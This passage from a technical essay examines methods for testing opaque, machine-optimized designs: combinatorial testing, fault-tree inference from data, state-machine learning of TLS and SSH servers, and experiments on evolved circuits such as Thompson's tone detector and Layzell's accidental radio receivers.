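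The advantage over random testing can be smaller than this. Kuhn describes a search for deadlocks in a network simulator with 31 million configurations. In a deadlock, traffic stops permanently. An array of 28 tests covering all pairs found none, and 752 tests covering all groups of four found 14. Random sets of 752 tests found 10 to 13 on average. Between 1.3% and 1.8% of the random tests deadlocked, which suggests that about half a million configurations can deadlock. Kuhn's figure of about 4 in 10 million is far too low because it divides the 14 deadlocks by the number of all configurations, though only 752 were tested.

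Covering arrays suit operating conditions better than component faults, because each test in an efficient array of on-off inputs turns on roughly half of them. Scaling up from the 34 switches suggests that about 65 tests would cover every triple of the 1,076 or so pixels in one of Chenna's chip components, whereas simulating each triple fault separately would take nearly 400 years. But each of the 65 tests would flip around 540 pixels, and the chip would presumably fail every time. To learn whether three faults are enough to cause a failure, reviewers have to keep the other parts working.

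Reviewers can also apply the idea to completed tests. Kuhn's coverage tool lists the combinations that a test set omits, and he demonstrates it on 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. For an opaque design, such a list would identify many of the untested regions.

### Whether the interaction rule holds for opaque designs

All the failures in NIST's table come from software that people wrote, and this may explain the pattern. If a program reaches a faulty instruction only through two branches, one requiring pressure below 10 and the other volume above 300, the failure needs both conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei looked at 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software and found that 74% involved one variable and 94% involved one or two. Only 19 involved seven or more. The model in Kacker and Kuhn's *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* uses the distribution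 of branch conditions and the share of combinations that testing has already covered, and it closely reproduces the recorded pattern.

A machine-optimized design might not follow this distribution. Programmers have to read the conditions they write, so they have a reason to keep them short that doesn't apply to an optimizer. A chip layout has no branches, and a trained neural network repeatedly computes weighted sums of many inputs.

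Suppose a design has 20 on-off inputs and fails when 12 or more are on. No combination of six conditions is enough to cause this failure, but it is easy to find by random testing, because about a quarter of all possible settings trigger it. Describing it is much harder, because a fault tree built only from AND and OR gates would have to represent 125,970 minimal cut sets, one for each way of choosing 12 inputs from 20. An analyst who recognized the pattern could replace them with a single voting gate, which passes on a failure when at least 12 of its 20 inputs occur.

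The records may also leave out complex failures. NIST could not classify 233 of the 342 medical device recalls, and failures with many conditions are probably harder to diagnose and describe. Depending on what happened in those 233 cases, testing all pairs could have detected from 31% to 99% of the recalled faults. Complex failures are also less likely to occur. If a failure needs seven independent conditions, each present a tenth of the time, it happens once in 10 million uses. On the other hand, some of the highest counts may be too high, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary when a browser or server report was unclear.

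Supporters of the rule can also cite experiments that do not depend on failure reports. NIST says that multiple studies found 4-way to 6-way tests detected every fault that exhaustive testing detected. Kuhn describes one of these studies, of the Document Object Model, a standard for how browsers represent web pages and respond to events such as mouse clicks. NIST had 36,626 tests covering every combination of selected values. A set of 1,818 tests, covering every combination of values for any four inputs, found all 72 failures that the full set found.

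This answers the worry about missing reports well, because nobody had to notice or diagnose the failures first. But the tests were exhaustive only for the selected values, and people had written the software. The tests for pairs found 27 failures and the tests for triples found no more than that, so a team that took this as a sign to stop would have missed the other 45. NIST says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

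There is little direct evidence of how many conditions combine to cause failures in trained networks. *TestifAI* (2026) observes that combinatorial testing in deep learning has aimed at diverse inputs and has not modeled how interactions affect a network's behavior. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) compares test sets covering combinations of two, three and four parameters on an object detector, and concludes that such tests will never reproduce the key quality figures given by the detector's developer. Pass rates from a covering array can differ from those in service for any kind of system, because the array gives rare combinations far more weight than they have in use. The experiment does not show how many conditions must combine for the detector to fail.

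Reviewers who can run the design can count the conditions behind a failure. They start from a failing run and return its inputs to their normal values one at a time. If the design still fails, they leave that input at normal, and if the failure stops, they put the input back to its value in the failing run. With 20 inputs this takes 20 further runs. If returning an input to normal never causes a failure, the conditions that remain are a minimal cut set. In the example with 12 of 20 inputs, 12 conditions would remain, and the reviewers would know that the interaction rule does not hold for their design.

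### Minimal cut sets from a table of faults

A minimal cut set with three events is a three-way interaction, and a complete list of the minimal cut sets contains everything needed to draw a fault tree. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, extract the list from a table in which each row records which parts have failed and whether the whole system failed. They use four steps from earlier work by Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues:

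1. Keep only the rows in which the system failed.
2. Find the row with the fewest faults and record those faults as a minimal cut set.
3. Delete every row that contains all of those faults.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rows are left.

One of their examples is a container seal, which fails if its contamination tape fails and an event called "basic cause seal failure" occurs. It also fails if the metal seal, a fused plug and at least two of three compression seals all fail. The seven possible faults can combine in 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 ways, and the container's seal fails in 44 of them.

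| Minimal cut set | Rows deleted | Rows left |
|---|---|---|
| Tape, basic cause | 32 | 12 |
| Metal seal, plug, compression seals 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Metal seal, plug, compression seals 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Metal seal, plug, compression seals 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 |

For the method to work, every combination of faults must appear in the table, every row must be correct, and an additional fault must never repair the system. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues met these conditions by generating 250,000 artificial records from a known fault tree, with each part broken half the time. They say that such a complete record is virtually impossible to obtain for a complex engineering system.

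A single wrong row can make the list of cut sets substantially wrong. If one record shows a system failure when only compression seal 1 has failed, the procedure lists that seal as a cut set by itself and deletes every failing row that contains it. This removes two of the real cut sets from the list.

A missing row can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the data has no row in which only the metal seal, the plug and compression seals 1 and 2 fail, because nobody has observed that combination. Among the remaining rows that include these four faults, those with the fewest faults also include either the tape or the basic cause, so the procedure treats a fifth fault as necessary. If each fault has a probability of 1%, the calculated probability of this route to failure is about 50 times too low.

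Experiments can fill the gaps that operating records leave. Reviewers of an opaque design could produce the whole table for the seal in 128 simulator runs. For 20 possible faults, the table has about a million rows and would take two years at one minute per run. But if adding a fault never makes a failed design work again, the reviewers can start with single faults, go on to pairs, and skip any combination that contains a known cut set. Testing up to four faults at a time would then take at most about 6,200 runs, or just over four days. This would find every minimal cut set of up to four faults, and the interaction rule would be the reviewers' only reason for not testing larger combinations.

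### Evolving a fault tree

A long list of cut sets is hard to read, so several groups have written programs that search for a compact tree. Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga (2019), in *Fault Trees from Data*, use an evolutionary search. It starts with two trees, one with all the basic events under a single AND gate and the other with them under a single OR gate. The program makes random changes, such as adding a gate, turning an AND into an OR, moving an event, or swapping branches between two trees. It keeps the trees that classify the most records correctly and repeats.

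The best fault tree was 99.7% accurate on 9,000 records of printer nozzles with eight possible causes of failure, and experts confirmed that the tree made sense. The significance of that accuracy depends on how often the nozzles failed, because always predicting "no failure" is also accurate when failures are rare.

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues improved the search by scoring each tree simultaneously on its size, its errors on the records, and how closely its minimal cut sets match those in the data. The last measure counts rare cut sets as well as common ones. They tested the program on a spacecraft propulsion system whose published fault tree has 23 gates and events. After about 20 minutes, it found a tree with 14 elements that reproduced the data perfectly. A search based on accuracy alone ran for about four hours, produced trees of up to 100 elements, and never reached a perfect fit.

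The program also ignored up to six irrelevant faults the researchers had added to the data, which is useful when nobody knows which parts matter. But all six test systems were small, with at most 13 different basic events, and the researchers expect the method to have trouble with many more. The method also uses only AND and OR gates, so it would need a great many of them to represent the "12 of 20" failure.

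*Fault Tree Inference using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms and Confusion Matrix-based Metrics*, by Jimenez, Rusnac and colleagues, describes a later version of the program. It adds scores based on the confusion matrix, a table that separates missed failures from false alarms. Hazard analysts need to distinguish the two because a missed failure is usually the more serious error.

### Why different trees fit the same data

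The 14-element tree and the published 23-element tree give the same result for every combination of faults. This is possible because the same logic can be written in several ways. For example, "A and B, or A and C" means the same as "A, and either B or C", but uses three gates instead of two. Linard and colleagues found that repeated runs of their program could return different trees for the same data.

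Trees of this kind have the same minimal cut sets and give the same failure probability. The choice between them still matters to engineers who want to follow a failure through the system and decide where to stop it. The published tree groups faults by how they spread through the equipment, while the program groups them to reduce the number of gates.

Different fault trees can fit incomplete data equally well but imply different causes. Linard and colleagues use the example of a lamp that fails when both of its batteries are low. If the batteries always run down together, the records look the same whether one low battery is enough to cause the failure or both are necessary. A reviewer can find out which is true by replacing one battery.

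A program can recover the intermediate events only if somebody has recorded them. In the lamp's tree, "battery failure" is the intermediate event between the two low batteries and the dark lamp. The program LIFT (Nauta, Bucur and Stoelinga, 2018) needs a column in the data for every such event. It uses the Mantel-Haenszel test, which checks whether two events still occur together among records that agree on the other events. Suppose two pumps often stop at the same time because both lose power. Among records with the same power status, the link between the pumps disappears, so LIFT does not treat one pump's failure as the cause of the other's. If nobody recorded the power status, the test cannot correct for it.

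The evolutionary programs don't need intermediate events, but the gates they produce have no stated physical meaning, so an engineer can't fit an alarm to one as they could fit a voltage alarm to detect "battery failure". Linard and colleagues also gave their program the top two layers of the correct tree, which made it more accurate and up to ten times faster. Reviewers of an opaque design usually have no such outline, because they don't know what happens between the inputs and the failure. Where they can attach probes, they could record internal signals and test whether any behaves like an intermediate event.

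Verkuil, Budde and Bucur (2022), in *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, applied LIFT to 31 million daily records from Dutch home heaters, with 27 sensors and 11 types of failure. For each type, a decision-tree algorithm first chose the sensor threshold that best separated faulty from normal operation, and LIFT then built trees from the resulting yes-or-no events. They scored each tree by how strongly the inputs of its top gate correlated with the failure, on a scale from −1 to 1.

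The trees for low water temperature scored as high as 0.96, but the heater triggers those warnings when the same temperature sensors reach 0 °C, so the trees mostly reproduced the heater's alarm rule. The score was about 0.3 for almost every other failure. For failures that experts understood well, they confirmed that the trees included the relevant sensors.

Even a relevant sensor may be recording an effect of the failure. For the failure "no flame signal", the algorithm set a threshold of 27.21 °C for the day's lowest return-water temperature. A heater without a flame stops heating its water, so the failure could easily have caused the low temperature. The data contain only daily summaries, which do not show whether the water cooled before or after the flame went out. An engineer could test whether cool water puts out the flame by feeding it into a working heater.

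## State machines recovered from security protocol software

The heater records left out the order of events, which is easier to study in network software because reviewers can send it messages in any order and record each reply. From enough replies, a program can work out the software's state machine, a diagram of its possible states and how each message moves it between them. A state is whatever the software keeps from past messages that still affects its future replies. Vaandrager points out in *Model Learning* (2017) that people learn to use a microwave oven in a similar way, by pressing its buttons.

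In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll recovered the state machines of nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. They sent messages, recorded the replies, and inspected the resulting diagrams by eye. In three of the nine, they found security flaws that were new to them. This is probably the clearest success of system identification on software with memory. Programmers wrote the software, so somebody could have found the flaws by reading the code, but the learning method did not use it.

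### How L* builds a state machine

The learning program used a modified version of L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). L* uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner tries one sequence of inputs from the starting state and observes the result. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete hypothesis to a teacher, which either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence for which the hypothesis gives the wrong result.

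Suppose a toy server accepts two messages, "key" and "finish". The connection opens when a finish arrives any time after a key, and then stays open. The server has three states, but the learner knows only the two messages and can see only whether the connection is open. The steps below follow the version of L* in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

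1. The learner checks the connection before any message, after a key, and after a finish. It is closed each time, so nothing yet distinguishes the three cases.
2. The first hypothesis therefore has a single state, in which the connection is always closed.
3. The learner submits this hypothesis as an equivalence query. The teacher returns the counterexample "key, finish", after which the real connection is open.
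4. The hypothesis treats a key as having no effect, so "key, finish" should end the same way as "finish" alone. It does not, so a key must lead to a new state, and sending a finish is the test that reveals it. The learner adds this test to its observation table as a new column.
5. The learner fills in the table with more membership queries. The row for "key, finish" matches neither known state, so it becomes a third state. Every further message now leads to a row that matches a known state.
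6. The learner submits the three-state hypothesis, and the teacher confirms it.

| Messages so far | Open now? | Open after one more finish? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Start |
| Key | No | Yes | Key received |
| Key, finish | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Finish | No | No | Start |
| Key, key | No | Yes | Key received |
| Key, finish, key | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Key, finish, finish | Yes | Yes | Open |

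The rows also supply the arrows of the diagram. For example, the fourth row shows that a finish at the start leads back to the start. The learner needed 11 different membership queries and two equivalence queries to predict the result of every sequence, of any length.

L* never needs more equivalence queries than the machine has states. With *m* states, *d* inputs and a longest counterexample of length *n*, it needs at most about *m*²(1 + *d*) + *m* log *n* membership queries. When L* learns a real server, its table records the server's replies instead of yes-or-no answers.

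### Flaws in the TLS diagrams

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the client sends four messages in the simplest case. ClientHello opens the negotiation, and ClientKeyExchange provides material for the secret keys. ChangeCipherSpec signals that the client will encrypt everything from then on. Finished contains a keyed checksum of the whole handshake, which lets the server detect tampering. The two sides can then exchange application data.

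De Ruiter and Poll gave the learner these four messages and four others: an empty certificate, ordinary application data, empty application data, and a heartbeat request, which keeps a connection alive. A test harness converted each one into a real network packet. They tested the servers in 14 versions of the nine implementations, but left out the heartbeat for two of the nine.

The machines had between 6 and 16 states. Each took 350 to 1,370 membership queries to learn, plus 517 to 26,353 test sequences to check the hypotheses. The fastest run took six minutes and the slowest just over eight hours.

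The researchers first looked for more than one path to the point where the client and server exchange application data. In the diagram for Java's TLS library, the normal path goes through all four handshake messages. A second path skips ChangeCipherSpec and goes directly from ClientKeyExchange to Finished. On this path, the server encrypts its own data but accepts unencrypted data from the client. Anyone on the network could read or alter what the client sends, and neither application would notice. Oracle fixed the flaw in January 2015, and the researchers confirmed the fix by learning the new version's state machine.

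The state machine recovered from the GnuTLS server contained a shadow copy of part of the handshake. A heartbeat request moved the server from a normal state to the matching shadow state, where the handshake continued but failed at the end. The researchers then read the code and found that the heartbeat erased the server's record of earlier messages, which it needed for the final checksum. If an attacker could make both sides erase their records at the same time, neither would detect tampering with those messages. A later version had 7 states instead of 12 and no shadow states.

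In one version of OpenSSL, an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made the server use the same keys in both directions. In an older version, the server accepted ChangeCipherSpec too early and computed its keys from public data. This flaw was already publicly known, and it appears in the diagram as the path through states 0, 1, 6, 9 and 12.

Hazard analysts can use these state machines directly. A HAZOP team that applies the guide word "no" to the ChangeCipherSpec message can follow the transitions to find the consequence of omitting it. Each dangerous path is also like a cut set whose events must happen in a particular order.

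Each of the four flaws requires only one change to the normal sequence, a missing, extra or early message. This resembles the pattern in NIST's failure reports, where one or two conditions cause most failures. But the tests were much better at finding short deviations than long ones, so the study cannot show that long ones are rare.

The method also finds only flaws in the order of messages. De Ruiter and Poll say it would have missed Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL bug that attackers triggered with a heartbeat request that gave a false length. Their harness sent heartbeat requests, but only valid ones.

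### Testing in place of a teacher

A real server cannot answer an equivalence query, so the learner uses conformance testing instead. It compares the server with the hypothesis on many input sequences and treats any difference in their outputs as a counterexample.

No finite set of tests can prove the hypothesis right. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024), Vaandrager and Melse explain that if the longest test has *N* inputs, a machine could behave as expected for the first *N* and differently afterward. The tester therefore has to assume something about the machine.

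The W-method, which De Ruiter and Poll used, assumes the machine has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis. For each known state, the tests bring the machine to that state, apply every sequence of *k* + 1 inputs, and then apply a few more inputs to identify the state it has reached. If the assumption holds and the machine passes, the hypothesis is correct for the infinitely many possible input sequences, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains.

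With *n* known states and *d* inputs, this takes roughly *n* × *d*<sup>k+1</sup> sequences, not counting the extra inputs that identify the final state. De Ruiter and Poll set *k* to 2, which gives about 3,600 sequences for a server with seven states and eight messages. With *k* = 5, there would be 1.8 million sequences, which would take six days at about 0.3 seconds per query, the study's rate for the later GnuTLS version. With *k* = 10, it would take almost 600 years.

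Once a TLS server has closed a connection, it cannot reply to further messages, so the learner does not need to test longer versions of that sequence. In a comparison on GnuTLS with a larger set of messages, skipping them cut the number of tests from 68,578 to 4,126. One implementation left its connections open after the handshake, so the shortcut helped less and the learner needed 26,353 tests.

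Allowing for only two extra states may be unrealistic, because a single additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method also works if every state of the real machine lies within *k* inputs of a state that the tests already reach. One learned model of a network server has 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the original guarantee covers machines with up to 57 states, while the new one includes machines with as many as 9,309.

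Finding counterexamples can be the hardest part in practice. Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, studied a controller used in printers and copiers. The learner built hypotheses well, but none of the existing test methods they tried worked for this controller, so they had to implement another to finish the model.

### The combination lock

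The worst case for any of these tests is the combination lock, which Moore introduced in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). The lock reveals its last state only after one exact sequence of inputs. Until then it gives the same reply to every input, and a wrong input sends it back to the start.

A combination lock with *n* states and *d* inputs has *d*<sup>n−1</sup> possible combinations, and Yannakakis explains in *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (2006) that the tester must try them all. With eight possible messages and a combination ten messages long, there are about 1.07 billion combinations. Trying them all at 0.3 seconds each would take about ten years.

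Until someone enters the full combination, the lock looks like a machine with one state, so L* does not help. It would propose that machine after a few queries, and almost any practical set of tests would be consistent with it. The stronger guarantee from Vaandrager and Melse does not help either, because the last state is ten inputs from the start.

The last state can remain unprobed even if reviewers have sent each of the ten messages thousands of times, because reaching it requires sending them in a particular order. A covering array of the messages would not help unless it also covered their order, up to the full length of the combination.

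De Ruiter and Poll give a similar example, a deliberate backdoor that opens when a particular message arrives 100 times. Counting to 100 requires about 99 extra states, so the W-method would need roughly 10<sup>89</sup> times as many tests. Reviewers who suspected a counter could instead send each of eight messages 100 times in a row from each of seven known states, which takes only 56 tests. As with the extreme settings in the three-way failure, this works only if the reviewers guess the right pattern.

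### Choosing the messages

De Ruiter and Poll could work with eight messages because they knew the protocol. They also needed a harness that could compute valid keys and checksums in any order, which is almost a TLS implementation. To apply the method to a trained controller that reads continuous sensor signals, reviewers would first have to divide the signals into a small number of inputs, and a poor choice could hide a failure.

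Research on SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote servers, shows why the choice of messages matters. Earlier studies used at most 21 messages and left out optional ones, which a client can repeat any number of times. The Terrapin attack, published in 2024, relied on inserting such messages into the handshake. SSH developers responded with a stricter handshake, in which the server must end the session if any unexpected message arrives.

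In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested ten SSH servers that support strict key exchange. They learned 33 state machines using 94 messages, including undefined ones and some that only a server should send. Seven of the ten servers violated the strict key exchange rules.

The most serious flaw was in a server written for the Erlang programming platform, which runs telecommunication systems. A request to open a command channel should have ended the handshake. In the diagram, it led to a new state, and a request to close the channel led back, which suggested the server was acting on these messages. The researchers investigated by hand and found that an attacker could run commands on the server without logging in. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

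The general test methods became too slow with so many messages. On one server with 86 messages, the researchers stopped a refinement of the W-method after 36 hours and 4.5 million queries. Their own method inserts up to two messages at every possible position in the normal handshake and adds some random sequences. It found the same six key-exchange states in 8,906 queries and less than four minutes. But it found only nine states in total, while a randomized general method found 38, mostly in the login stage, which the researchers were not studying.

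Learning did not finish for two of the servers, or for a third in one of its modes. The researchers stopped it after an hour and used the latest hypothesis. Using one of these unfinished models, they found a serious flaw that lets an attacker log a victim into the attacker's own account. Researchers can confirm a flaw suggested by an incomplete model by replaying the suspicious sequence on the server, but they cannot use the model to show that the server has no other flaws.

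### Resets and repeatable replies

Each TLS query started with a new connection, which returned the server to the same starting state. According to Yannakakis, without a reliable reset, a tester may be unable to determine which state a machine started in, even with its complete state diagram. A physical design may also warm up or wear between tests, so the same sequence may give different results.

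L* also assumes that the machine always gives the same replies to the same sequence. This assumption can fail over the internet, where network delays can look like missing replies and one address may lead to several computers running different software. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, tested what happens in these conditions by trying to learn the machines of TLS servers at 7,337 domains, using up to 60 messages. When replies conflicted, the learner repeated the sequence seven times and accepted the most common answer.

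They obtained 1,304 state machines, about 18% as many as the domains they started with. An attacker could bypass the handshake check on 11 domains, and two leaked information about encrypted data. Majority voting has a drawback for hazard analysis, because if a design fails in one run out of seven, the vote removes that failure from the model. Reviewers should therefore keep the minority replies and investigate them separately.

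Some software has no finite state machine to learn. OpenSSL stored heartbeat requests during the handshake and answered them afterward, so each additional request created another state. De Ruiter and Poll had to remove the heartbeat from the set of messages before learning could finish. In a neural network with continuous internal memory, every input could likewise create another state.

### Recognizing a fault in the diagram

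A learned state machine shows what the software does, but reviewers still have to decide which behavior is wrong. The TLS standard describes the normal handshake but leaves developers much freedom, especially in handling errors. All nine servers had different state machines, and most had no known security flaw. Checking whether only the intended path led to application data was enough to expose the flaw in Java's library.

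*From Automata Learning to Model Checking* (2025) automates the comparison of a learned state machine with general security rules. Its program labels the machine with properties such as whether the user has logged in, and a model checker then searches the machine for violations. The search is exhaustive for the learned model but doesn't cover states that the learner missed. Reviewers of an opaque design may have similar rules, such as "never open both valves at once", even without a full standard.

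### Learning larger machines

*Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) extends learning to very large or infinite sets of inputs by labeling each arrow with a condition instead of a single message. For a controller, the condition could be "pressure above 10", so the learner would not have to treat every pressure as a separate input.

Other researchers learn each component of a system separately. Three components with 20 states each can form a system with 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 states, but learning them separately requires finding only 60. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025) presents this approach for engineers who assemble black-box components and know how they connect.

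The program in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) automatically works out how to divide a system into components. On most of the benchmark systems with parallel components, it greatly reduced the number of queries. Membership queries fell by up to five orders of magnitude, but equivalence queries, the step that limits the guarantee on the learned model, fell by at most one.

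*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) applies the idea to systems whose behavior depends on elapsed time. Its main tests used 240 randomly generated networks, with a limit of 300 seconds each. On some systems, the extra work of combining the parts may cancel the savings.

These savings depend on the system having separable parts. Engineers usually build systems that way because it makes them easier to design and repair. That reason doesn't apply to an optimizer, and the irregular layouts of the computer-designed chips suggest that its designs may not divide as neatly.

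## An evolved circuit and a microprocessor examined by experiment

Reviewers with access to a design's parts can experiment on them as well as on its inputs. They can switch off a part, move it, or record its signals while the design runs. Researchers have done this to a circuit produced by evolutionary search and to a microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They never fully explained the evolved circuit, but they learned enough to answer one question about its safety. Standard methods of analysis failed to recover how the microprocessor works, even with perfect data.

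### A tone detector evolved on one chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first circuit to evolve directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections software can rewrite. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved it on a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's array of cells. Each cell can compute a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbors, and 1,800 bits determine what the 100 cells compute and how they connect.

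The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. Engineers normally give such a circuit a clock or a timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the faster tone repeats every 0.1 milliseconds, so the cells had to respond to time differences at least 20,000 times longer than their delays.

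The search started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits. The program loaded each setting onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It copied the best setting unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by recombining and mutating high scorers. None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. By about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final design. The run took two to three weeks.

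### Clamping the cells

Thompson first traced the wiring back from the output and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to it. He then used a program to find which cells mattered. The program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. It released the cell if performance fell, left it clamped otherwise, and then picked another. At the end, 32 cells remained that could not be clamped without reducing the circuit's performance.

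This search can handle cells that back each other up because earlier clamps stay in place. If either of two cells is enough, the program clamps whichever it picks first, and the other then becomes essential. The cells left unclamped can do the job together, though a different order of clamping might leave a different set.

Clamping any one of the cells in the top-left corner did too little harm for the tests to detect, but the loss was noticeable once the program had clamped them all. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch infrequent stray pulses. Screening can fail in the same way. Twenty inputs that each account for 0.4% of the variance would all fall below a 1% cutoff, although together they could account for 8%.

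Several of the 32 cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or delayed the output slightly, but clamping one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its result. An FMEA team working from the wiring diagram would have recorded "no effect" for all the grey cells.

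### How the circuit responds to a single pulse

Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, tried to find out how the remaining cells worked. They first assumed that every cell behaved as an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram with several feedback loops. One input to a gate can sometimes make the others irrelevant. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 whenever any input is 1. When the tone is high, a cascade of gates like this breaks every feedback loop in two parts of the circuit, labeled A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in A and B settles to a fixed value and stays there until the tone goes low. The third part, C, is a loop that holds the output.

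A square-wave tone is a series of pulses, so they also tried single pulses. After a pulse of 50 microseconds, half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone, the output went high. After a pulse of 500 microseconds, half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone, it went low. The output changed only after the pulse ended, and settled within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit had been still for almost the entire pulse, yet its response depended on how long the pulse lasted.

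Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption dropped to its idle level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time. This sometimes disrupted the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working and saw no activity. They also built a detector for very brief pulses from two other cells, and it detected none. A simulation of the circuit never reproduced its behavior, even when they varied the time delays and stray capacitances. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate chips with similar relative delays, and that version did not work either.

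They found a better clue by going back to the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function did not use.

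Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way after each pulse. Parts B and C turn a difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output, and the researchers could reproduce that step in simulation. This mechanism also explained the grey cells, which all lie on or next to the paths of signals leaving part A, where small changes in delay affect the result.

Nobody found out how the length of the pulse sets the starting state of part A. Thompson and Layzell ruled out ordinary circuit activity, self-heating, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere on the chip during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

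### A safety question answered without a full explanation

An evolutionary search can test each candidate only briefly, so it could select a circuit that works for hours and then changes its behavior. Even simple systems with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to a different pattern without any outside disturbance. By the 3/*n* rule, a short test cannot exclude an event that rare.

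Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehavior was highly unlikely, even without knowing how the circuit measured time. Every time the tone goes high, it forces the circuit into a stable logic state. With a 1 kHz tone this happens 1,000 times a second, so an unusual pattern in the feedback loops has no chance to develop over minutes or hours. Each pulse would also erase any count, so the loops in A and B could not contain the hidden counters and combination locks that make state machines so hard to test.

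The argument has some gaps. Part C keeps the previous output through each pulse, so one bit of history survives the reset. The unexplained timing effect depends on something that changes during the pulse, after the gates have settled, and nobody knows whether it could carry over from one cycle to the next. The reset also requires the tone to keep going high, so a HAZOP team that applied the guide word "no" to the input would need a separate test with the line held low. Finally, resetting the logic does not undo changes in the components caused by aging or temperature drift.

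Thompson and Layzell could not have made this argument from experiments on the inputs and outputs alone. They had the chip's complete configuration and knew how logic gates behave, so they could predict the reset from the diagram and then confirm it by measurement. Reviewers who can only send tones to a sealed box would see the same correct outputs but have no reason to expect them to continue.

### Inputs that were on nobody's list

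Sensitivity analysis starts from a list of inputs, which for the tone detector would probably have included the tone's frequency and perhaps its voltage. On Thompson's bench, frequency alone determined the output, so its first-order index would have been close to 1 and reviewers would have seen no sign of a missing input. Changes to the circuit's surroundings showed that other inputs also affected the output.

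| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip warmed to 43.0 °C | Output no longer steady for the 10 kHz tone |
| Chip cooled to 23.5 °C | Output no longer steady for the 1 kHz tone |
| Circuit moved to another region of the same chip | Score fell by about 7% |
| Circuit loaded onto another chip of the same type | Performance fell |

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed between about 26 °C and 36 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Outside the original range, the circuit still responded to frequency, but it switched at different frequencies.

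The individual chip, the temperature and the position of the cells were all inputs to this design, but they had been constant or nearly constant throughout the search. An input that never varies contributes nothing to the variance of the output, so its sensitivity index is zero, however strongly it would affect the output if it varied.

Bird and Layzell describe stranger examples in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell used an evolutionary search to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in this case with a target frequency of 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some of the others produced circuits that scored well without oscillating stably. These circuits had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring rule rewarded strong output, and the radio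 signals were steady enough to pass as oscillation during the two-millisecond measurement.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the design restored the oscillation, with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had depended on the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because it gave current a path to 0 volts. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

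Reviewers can look for missing inputs by repeating runs. They set all the listed inputs to the same values twice, on different days or different copies of the design, and compare the outputs *Y* and *Y*′. If the unlisted conditions vary independently between the two runs, their joint total-order index is

*S*<sub>T,unlisted</sub> = E[(*Y* − *Y*′)²] / 2V(*Y*)

This is the formula from the Sobol calculation, with everything missing from the list treated as a single input. If the output has a variance of 4 and the average squared difference between repeats is 1, the unlisted conditions have an index of 1/8, or 12.5%. Part of this may be ordinary measurement noise, but a large value is a reason for the reviewers to keep looking for unlisted conditions.

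Repeating runs on the same bench would not have revealed the oscilloscope's role, because the oscilloscope was always connected. Reviewers have to change the surroundings on purpose, for instance by moving the design to another building, changing the power supply, or removing the measuring equipment. Even then, they can never be sure they have changed everything that matters.

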